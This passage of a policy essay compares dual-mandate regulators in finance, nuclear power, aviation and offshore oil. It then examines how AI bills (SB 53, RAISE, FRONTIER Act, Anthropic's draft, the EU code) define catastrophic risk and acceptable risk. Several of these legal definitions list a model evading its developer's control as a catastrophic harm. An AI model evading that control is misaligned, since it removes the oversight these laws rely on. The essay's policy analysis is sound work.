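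*Growing pains* (2025), a report by the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, examined the objective, and its subtitle calls for "clarity and culture change". The Treasury welcomed the report in September 2025 and said its recommendations matched the government's new growth strategy for financial services, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT and PRA respond to House of Lords Committee' report* (2025). The committee was not satisfied and wrote back in October.

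A Treasury letter in December listed the committee's remaining concerns (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The committee said that the government had not produced evidence that growth in finance leads to growth in the wider economy, and that Parliament still couldn't measure how well the regulators were supporting growth. It also considered the regulators' published metrics inadequate. *HMT's second response to House of Lords Committee's report on growth* (A&O Shearman, 2025) reports that the Treasury acknowledged these concerns and reaffirmed its commitment to the objective.

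Better statistics would be of limited help. The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so an error of half a percentage point in a growth forecast amounts to £15 billion. If a new rule added £1 billion to output, nobody could detect it in the national figures. In its response to the committee, the FCA cited Britain's position as the second-biggest financial services centre and Europe's top destination for investment in financial technology. Those facts are encouraging, but Britain was a leading centre long before 2023, so they can't show what the objective has added.

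In the earlier theory, politicians could measure growth but not safety. The British experience suggests that a regulator's effect on growth is also hard to measure when it is small.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

The FCA has asked the government to define how much risk the regulator should tolerate. When the Lords debated *Growing pains* on 11 March 2026, one peer supported more tolerance of risk and lighter regulation, but argued that ministers had to be "much clearer about what is acceptable" and should accept a share of the blame when things go wrong (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). The same peer admitted having helped Parliament add to an "ever-growing list of objectives". Elsewhere in the transcript, a speaker recalls "rather confused discussions" with the FCA about its request.

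A regulator has good reason to make such a request. If it approves more firms and one collapses, the victims will blame the regulator, and it will get little credit for the firms that succeed. A published standard would let it show that it had followed instructions. Ministers have the opposite incentive, because if they announce an acceptable number of failures, they will have to defend that number after the first failure.

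The government seems not to have set such a standard for regulators in general. In June 2026 the Commons Public Accounts Committee found that neither the Treasury nor the business department had explained how much risk they expected regulators to accept, or given examples of how taking more risk would raise national output (Beyond the Vote, *Regulating for growth*, 2026).

The new financial services bill had its first reading in the Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The FCA and the PRA would have to publish a long-term strategy at least once every five years and would face shorter deadlines for deciding applications, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT consultation response on cross-cutting reforms in the UK regulatory environment* (2026). The UK Government explained in a letter to two peers that each strategy must take full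 account of the regulator's objectives and have regard to the regulatory principles and the Treasury's recommendations. Deloitte expects in *King's Speech 2026* (2026) that the have-regard duties will carry less weight in day-to-day decisions as a result.

This would improve on Tucker's principles. A long list of considerations gives officials an excuse for almost any rule, because at least one item will usually support it. With a strategy, a regulator would have to explain in advance how it meant to balance its aims, and Parliament could compare later rules with the explanation. But the regulators would still write the strategies, and they could have regard to a minister's recommendation without following it.

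### The dispute over the secondary objective

Critics fear that the objective politicises rules meant to keep banks safe. Governments want growth before the next election, while the benefits of capital rules may not be visible until a crisis many years later. Banks can now argue that a rule they dislike breaches a statutory duty as well as costing them money. The critics have a precedent in the FCA's predecessor, which had to have regard to Britain's competitive position before the financial crisis and whose supervision was weak. Parliament dropped that duty after the crisis. But banks also failed in countries whose regulators had no such duty, so it can't be the whole explanation.

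Supporters reply that regulators have always made this trade-off. A regulator that cared only about soundness could require banks to fund every loan entirely with capital, but none does, because lending would become much more expensive. They argue that the objective makes officials explain a choice they would otherwise make quietly. The Basel documents partly support this. The PRA openly named competitiveness as a reason for the delay and described adjustments it had made for the same purpose, so critics can see the reasoning they need to challenge.

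However, the PRA disclosed its reasons without stating how much additional risk it had accepted to support growth. Legislators can see that it made a trade-off, but they can't judge whether it was a good one. The charge of politicisation is also difficult to prove from this case, because the PRA already had to consider competitiveness and might have waited for the Americans anyway.

For an AI regulator, the supporters' argument is strongest if officials would feel pressure to help the industry whether or not the law mentioned it. They almost certainly would, given large AI companies and worried ministers. A secondary growth objective could make this pressure visible, provided the law also fixed an acceptable level of risk. Without that limit, the regulator's current leaders would decide for themselves what "secondary" meant.

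## Agencies told both to promote an industry and to keep it safe

The FCA and the PRA had been protecting customers and depositors for ten years when Parliament asked them to help the economy grow. Other regulators had to promote an industry and keep it safe from the start, which is closer to what legislators seem to want when they ask an AI body for both safety and innovation. Three American agencies had this double duty, in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. Critics blamed it for weak regulation in all three cases, and the government responded by changing the agency or its mandate. The evidence that the double duty was the main cause is weaker than those reforms suggest.

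### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging and licensing these reactors. The Act called for wide participation in atomic energy "to the maximum extent consistent with" national security and public health and safety. On paper, safety limited promotion, much as price stability limits what the Bank of England may do for growth. But the Act had no equivalent of the Bank's inflation target, so the AEC largely decided for itself what was consistent with safety.

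The AEC saw the difficulty early. It put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963. But critics increasingly alleged that the AEC's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one, as the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan describes in *Structured to Fail?* (2012). In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation.

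In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the U.S. Congress declared it "in the public interest" to separate licensing and regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) other functions. President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the AEC's break-up. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a second agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over development.

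Less than five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found evidence that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. This is plausible because the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. But the accident is a poor test of the split, because the AEC had approved the reactor's construction before the NRC licensed it to operate.

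### The FAA after the ValuJet crash

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 told what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety. The two aims had equal standing. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of letting the airline's cost-cutting affect safety, and the transport secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to re-examine the agency's "dual mandate", according to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*

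Congress changed the law that October in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but the section removed only some of the promotional language. The House of Representatives had wanted to remove it from two parts of the law. The Senate had wanted to keep the FAA's duty to encourage civil aeronautics and add a duty to encourage safety. The negotiators adopted the House's wording for one part and the Senate's for the other. In the conference report, they explained that safety and security were the FAA's highest priority, but that they didn't intend to change its organisation or functions. They wanted to address "public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety.

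The current U.S. Code lists matters that the head of the FAA must consider to be in the public interest. The first is "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce", and the third is "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology". Congress therefore replaced two equal aims with something closer to a ranking, but it kept the aim of promoting aviation and did not specify how much safety is enough.

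### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, with Boeing employees doing much of the work on the agency's behalf. In 2020, after an investigation, the Democratic majority on the House transport committee blamed Boeing for withholding information about the software and blamed the FAA for weak oversight.

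The crashes show that the 1996 amendment was not enough to prevent a serious failure of certification. They don't establish whether deleting the promotional duty would have been enough, because Congress never fully deleted it. Even a mandate focused only on safety might not have prevented the failure, because a regulator can still miss a danger if it depends on the company for information. The European Union's aviation safety agency, whose founding law makes a high level of safety its principal objective, had approved the same aircraft, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

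The FAA also had to decide how much risk to accept. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials could argue that the danger over a few months was small, critics could reply that no airline passenger would have accepted it, and the words "highest priorities" don't determine who is right.

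Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers, most recently in a law passed weeks before the first crash. It changed direction in December 2020 with a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do delegated work. The new law addressed gaps in the FAA's powers and information, which were at least as much to blame as the wording of its aims. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models would face the same problem, even if its objective were clear.

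### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan tested whether agencies with mixed duties usually do worse, which individual failures can't show. He used scores that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, taking only the part that measured how far a programme had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, giving more weight to programmes with more money. An agency counted as "multiple-purpose" if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

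| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the other agencies taken together, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and adjusted for their funding. Most other combinations of functions, such as research with grants, had no clear effect, so having several functions does not by itself explain the lower scores.

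He also found that agencies with mixed duties performed worse on both their regulatory and their other programmes, which scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. This counts against the usual explanation that these agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work, because their regulatory programmes should then have scored worse than the rest.

Carrigan also looked at surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008. In mixed agencies, 29 per cent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent in the other two groups. This difference explained part of the gap in performance, but a significant gap remained. His follow-up study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, suggests that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards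 the same people or firms. An agency would be in that position if it had to help a company grow while deciding whether its product is too dangerous to sell.

The scores are limited evidence about safety. A lax regulator with easy goals could score well, and a mixed agency in the data might combine regulation with research or public services without promoting the industry it regulated. The scoring may also have been political, since agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher under Bush's budget office. The difference in reputation between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points. Carrigan adjusted for this bias, and the gap between mixed agencies and the others remained. But he couldn't run an experiment, and Congress may give mixed duties to agencies whose work is already unusually difficult.

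### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service (MMS) most closely. The interior secretary, James Watt, created it in 1982. It leased seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The main offshore drilling law calls for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". As in the nuclear law of 1954, safety limited development on paper, but the phrase left officials to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

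In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, killed 11 people and led to a spill of roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil. Government investigators had already found that some staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from oil companies. A month after the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 separate bodies were handling revenue, leasing and safety.

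Carrigan found little support for the theory behind the break-up, that the MMS went easy on drillers because more drilling meant more revenue. The revenue staff had their own division, based largely in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast. The two divisions were so separate that the offshore one made revenue collection harder by not passing on production data that the auditors needed. Congress let the MMS spend some of the rent from oil leases, which critics also objected to, but it fixed the amount in advance. This rent came from leases that weren't yet producing oil, so approving more drilling would have reduced it.

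The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because the same division handled both. Watt had combined them because the two agencies that previously shared the work had duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. Carrigan accepts that the combination could have led the MMS to neglect one of its duties, but he asks why the neglected duty would be safety.

Carrigan attributes the MMS's emphasis on production to politics. A 1995 law reduced royalties on deepwater oil, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998. In 2006 Congress told the MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. From the mid-1990s, Congress held no hearings focused on offshore regulation, and polls showed growing support for production. To put safety first, the MMS would have had to resist Congress, the president, the industry and much of the public. Carrigan doubts that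 a regulator with a single purpose would have acted very differently. A Cato Institute review of his work notes that politicians had generally praised the MMS before the spill.

This argument is more convincing as a defence of the revenue duty than of the leasing duty. Congress could order the MMS to lease more seabed because leasing was part of the agency's job. A separate safety body would have faced the same political pressure, but it could have refused a risky well without failing at any of its duties. It is hard to know whether it would have refused. The safety body that replaced the MMS tightened its well-control rules in 2016 and loosened them in 2019, after a new president took office. This fits Carrigan's view that a regulator's priorities depend on more than its structure.

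### Why reforms after disasters are hard to judge

Governments often redesign regulators soon after a disaster. After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, for example, Japan moved nuclear regulation out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This timing makes it hard to tell whether the old design caused the disaster, or whether the new one prevented another.

Suppose an industry has a 1 in 20 chance of a disaster each year, and the government splits its regulator after one happens. If the split achieves nothing, there is still a 60 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without a disaster. If the split halves the risk, the chance is 78 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the reform had worked, and one new disaster wouldn't prove that it had failed.

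After a disaster, companies also become more careful, regulators get more money and journalists pay attention, so safety could improve even if the reorganisation did harm. The choice of cases is also biased, because investigators look for conflicting duties at agencies that have just failed and seldom study agencies with the same duties and no disaster. Politicians also have a reason to blame an agency's structure, since otherwise they may have to admit that they asked for more drilling or cheaper flights.

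Carrigan's comparison largely avoids this problem, because it covers agencies with and without disasters and its data end before the MMS was broken up. The AEC is also a partial exception, since no comparable accident prompted its division. In *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (Policy Perspectives, 2018), Carrigan discussed the need to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster. For AI, this is a reason to settle a regulator's mandate before a catastrophe, when legislators can still consider the drawbacks of different designs.

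### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new mission

Fifty years after Congress removed promotion from nuclear regulation, it began to move in the other direction with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. No accident prompted the act. Its supporters wanted more nuclear power and thought the NRC was holding it back. The act required the NRC to revise its mission statement to provide for efficient regulation that does not unnecessarily limit the benefits to society, according to *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear energy. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), another advocacy group, says this was the first time Congress had dictated parts of the statement.

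The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) 2022 mission statement committed it to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". *NRC Approves Updated Mission Statement* (2025) gives the new version, which says the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, through "efficient and reliable" licensing and oversight. Read literally, this means the NRC keeps people safe by enabling nuclear power. That works when a reactor is safe, but the NRC also protects the public by refusing to license a dangerous reactor, which does not enable nuclear power.

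The commissioners disagreed about how much to change the mission statement. *Commissioner Caputo's Comments on SECY-24-0083* rejected the options from the NRC's lawyers as a "missed opportunity" that would do little to change the status quo. Wright talked to his colleagues and then proposed new language in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, where he also wrote that enabling safe use did not mean losing sight of the NRC's "non-promotional role". In a vote published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another commissioner agreed with Wright and pointed out that the ADVANCE Act requires the statement to remain consistent with the laws of 1954 and 1974.

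A mission statement doesn't override those laws, so the NRC must still ensure adequate protection. The agency also has numerical safety goals, which neither statement mentions. The new wording matters mainly because it influences decisions left to staff's discretion, such as whether to ask a company for another test.

President Trump went further in May 2025. His Executive Order 14300 directed that the NRC's mission include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety, and required the NRC to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors. The following month he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. By Tucker's standards the dismissal mattered as much as the new wording, because Tucker treats job security for policymakers as one mark of an independent agency.

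In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) sent Congress a report on its new mission and its guidance for staff. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026) the following May, one speaker said that the new mission statement was "paying dividends" and praised the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, for making sure that the agency reviewed licences efficiently. The speaker linked the new mission to the need to "rapidly expand nuclear capacity".

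Faster licensing is a benefit if the old reviews were wasteful. But it is also the easiest result to measure, and the theory of multiple tasks predicts that effort will move towards it. Nobody could tell after 16 months whether the change had made a serious accident more likely, because new reactors take years to build and accidents are rare.

The history of nuclear regulation suggests that politicians demand stricter rules when people are worried and faster approvals when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. An AI regulator could face similar pressure. If it prevented catastrophes for twenty years, some legislators would probably take that as evidence that it was too cautious.

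### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined promotion with control since 1957, and governments have never split it up. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. It checks this through inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, which mainly address the danger of a government secretly making weapons. National regulators are responsible for licensing reactors.

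Governments joined the two aims deliberately. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for help with nuclear medicine, agriculture and power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, contains a similar bargain. An agency that only inspected might therefore have a clearer mandate, but fewer countries might accept its inspections. Congress didn't have this problem when it divided the AEC, because American companies had to obey the new regulator whether or not it offered them anything.

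After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, which was the worst failure of safeguards. Iraq had accepted safeguards, but the inspectors had mostly checked the material and sites that it declared. As with the 737 MAX, limits on what inspectors could see contributed a lot to the failure. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that adopt it, but the promotional aim stayed in the statute.

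Safeguards also have a more specific goal than most safety mandates. Inspectors try to detect in time if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A separate IAEA department does this work, but it answers to the same director general as the promotional departments. Promotion can still undermine control, because some of the knowledge needed for a civilian programme is also useful for making weapons.

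An international AI body could face the same bargain. Poorer countries might accept inspections of their data centres in return for access to advanced models, but the body would then spread some of the capabilities it is meant to control.

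## Whether "catastrophic risk" can be defined clearly enough to be an objective

The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium gives inspectors a definite quantity to look for. American AI laws set numerical thresholds too, usually more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds define a catastrophe, but a regulator also has to know how large a chance of one to allow.

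### What a risk objective has to fix

Suppose a legislature told a regulator "to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI". Officials couldn't apply this until somebody had settled six things:

1. Causes. A biological attack presumably counts, but a stock market crash set off by trading models might not.
2. Size of harm, in deaths, injuries or money.
3. Probability. Almost any model could conceivably contribute to a disaster, so the law needs some point at which a risk is likely enough to count.
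4. Period. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years. Ten models that each carry that risk come to about 1 in 100 in a single year.
5. Causal contribution. A terrorist who used a model may also have used a textbook, a search engine and a rented laboratory.
6. Acceptable risk level, once the developer has taken precautions.

The probability at which a risk starts to count can be lower than the highest probability the law accepts. For example, a law could require developers to study every risk above 1 in a million a year, but stop the developers only when a risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year.

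### How the laws and bills define the risk

Most American texts now follow the wording of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

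- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Amendments then removed that ban and brought the text close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related law.

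SB 53 lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. The largest developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a plan for managing that risk and follow it. A developer could comply with lax thresholds as long as it published and followed them.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would apply nearly the same definition across the country. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". It also excludes three kinds of risk:

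- information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind
- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it

A falling share price does not count as property damage.

This definition is fairly precise, though hard cases remain. If a model combined facts from forty published papers into a workable but unpublished plan for making a toxin, officials would have to decide whether the papers already contained the plan in "substantially similar form". Ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people would fall outside the definition unless someone treated them as a "single incident".

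Anthropic has a narrower proposal. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among legislators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale, 50 people or $1 billion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists three causes of harm that would qualify: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not on the list.

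The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" broadly. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act sets no number of deaths or sum of money as the threshold for a significant impact. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, specifies some of the causes by naming four risks that developers who follow it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

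Under the code, each developer writes its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, justifies them and goes ahead only if the model meets them. This is stricter than SB 53 because the Commission can challenge a weak justification, but the developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable.

| Text | Causes | Size of harm | Probability and period | Causal contribution | Acceptable risk level |
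|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Three listed | More than 50 people or $1bn | "Foreseeable and material"; no period | Material | Developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Same | Same | Material | Developer chooses |
| FRONTIER Act | Three listed, with cyber weapons added | Same | Same, plus "imminent" for emergency orders | Material | Benefits must outweigh risk |
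| Anthropic's draft | Three listed, fewer weapons | Same | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | Risk must come from a listed cause | No general level reported |
| EU AI Act and code | Open in the Act; four named in the code | "Significant impact" | "Reasonably foreseeable"; no period | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Developer proposes, Commission supervises |

All the American texts are clear about the size of the harm and fairly clear about its causes. None gives a numerical probability or time period. Only the FRONTIER Act has a general rule for how much risk is acceptable, and that rule depends on the model's benefits.

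### Who applies the FRONTIER Act's standard

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The bill does not state the Under Secretary's objectives. The closest it comes is its standard for the IVOs, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

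Developers fall into three groups. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending must hire an IVO to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

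An IVO would report at least every six months, with access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. If it found a weakness, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether it considered the response adequate.

To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find that every part of it is adequate to achieve the standard. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

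Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it doesn't write today's technical tests into law. He expects competition to attract good engineers and reward good work. But because each developer chooses its IVO, competition could also reward IVOs that make generous estimates of a model's benefits. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government report on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

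### The balancing test inside the standard

A developer's precautions are acceptable under the bill if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praised the bill for setting "one public standard". The standard is single in form, but an IVO can't apply it without deciding how much economic benefit is worth how many deaths. Officials had to choose between rules A, B and C because the same weight was missing.

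In a hypothetical example, a model might cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. The IVO values each death at $13 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, so the loss would be $13 trillion. The IVO expects the model to bring $20 billion in benefits.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Result against benefits of $20bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3bn | Acceptable |
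| 1 in 1,000 | $13bn | Acceptable |
| 1 in 650 | $20bn | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | $130bn | Not acceptable |

The result changes at a probability of about 1 in 650. If the IVO's experts can only narrow the probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the test is inconclusive, and the IVO has to decide how cautious to be because the bill doesn't specify which end of the range to use.

The benefits are just as open to argument. If they were $200 billion, the model would pass even with a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people. If a rival's model already provided $18 billion of the $20 billion, the extra benefit would be only $2 billion, and the model would fail if that chance were above 1 in 6,500. The bill doesn't specify whether to count total or extra benefits, or over how many years.

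Its wording also includes only the harms in the definition of catastrophic risk, but seems to include benefits of every kind. At $13 million each, 51 deaths come to $663 million, so a literal reader could accept a model that was certain to kill 51 people in return for $20 billion in benefits. An IVO would surely refuse to certify such a model, but it would need grounds other than the arithmetic.

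The test also requires less than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. A safeguard costing $100 million that cut the risk in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce expected harm by $11.7 billion, so it would clearly be worth buying. But the model already passes without it, and the bill has the IVO recommend only the corrections "necessary to achieve" the acceptable level. An IVO could still recommend the safeguard by arguing that the estimates were too uncertain to do without it.

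There is a good argument for weighing benefits, because a model that helped to cure common cancers might save far more people than it endangered, and more people would die if a regulator ignored this. American regulators weigh benefits against risks when they approve medicines. But the comparison has limits, because trials measure a drug's effects before approval, and the patients who bear its risks are mostly the ones it might help. A frontier model's customers and shareholders receive much of the benefit, while people who never used it bear the risk.

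In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the bill lets companies do the cost-benefit analysis themselves, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky models. The bill's text largely supports him on a model's initial release. A developer sets its own risk thresholds, and its safety plan has to explain how it decides whether to deploy a model. An IVO can report that the precautions are inadequate, but no provision directly forbids the release of a model that fails the test. The Under Secretary could perhaps close part of this gap, because the bill requires the official to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

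### The separate test for emergency orders

The bill sets a different test for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The Secretary does not weigh benefits in making this finding. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. The fine for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day.

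This test looks more like a single objective, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either. "Imminent" describes when the harm might happen, not how likely it is. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack next week could be imminent, and the Secretary decides whether it is also "material".

The balancing test limits when an IVO must report an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if the model fails the balancing test in a way that poses such a risk. If a very profitable model posed an imminent catastrophic risk but its benefits were larger than the risk, it would pass the test, and the IVO would have no duty to refer it. The Secretary could still issue an order, but would have to learn of the danger in some other way.

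A model can also fail the balancing test without posing an imminent risk. In that case, the IVO can recommend changes and the developer must respond, but the Secretary cannot use emergency powers. Fathom wants the government to have more tools in such cases to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge is a useful check on a government that might act for political reasons. Anthropic also has an interest in this, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty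 reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which he had earlier described as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

### The bill's prospects

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena reported that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

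Trahan may go ahead with her rewrite of the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the balancing test.

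The new version could correct another weakness in the current bill, which lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but never lower it. King points out that better training methods may produce equally capable models with less computation. A dangerous model below the threshold would fall outside the standard, however well the bill defined catastrophic risk.

### Nuclear safety has numbers

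Nuclear regulation shows that a government can put a figure on acceptable risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two goals. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of being killed in an accident, and no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer. The first limit is equivalent to a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. In practice, staff translate the goals into engineering targets, such as keeping the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year.

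The same approach would be fairly strict for AI. If a catastrophe killed a million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, each person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 340. To keep everybody's annual risk below 1 in 2 million, the annual probability of the catastrophe would have to be below about 1 in 6,000. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. Unlike the balancing test, this approach would set the same limit however profitable the model was.

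However, the commissioners chose these goals themselves, and the goals are not the legal test for a licence. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it with a number. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider them when it requires more safety than that.

Britain combines a limit with a balancing test in a similar way. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive published guidance on how much risk is tolerable. Under this guidance, if an industrial activity exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, that risk is generally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, regulators usually ask for no further precautions. Between those levels, a company must keep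 reducing the risk until the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Unlike a fixed level, this gives companies a reason to keep improving. The British approach would require the $100 million safeguard in the earlier example, because the safeguard costs far less than the harm it prevents.

The executive's 2001 guidance also sets a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which is also the figure in the American AI laws. It treats such an accident as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people passed the FRONTIER Act's test. If that is an annual probability, it is five times the British limit, for an accident that would kill 20,000 times as many people.

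### A single objective with no number

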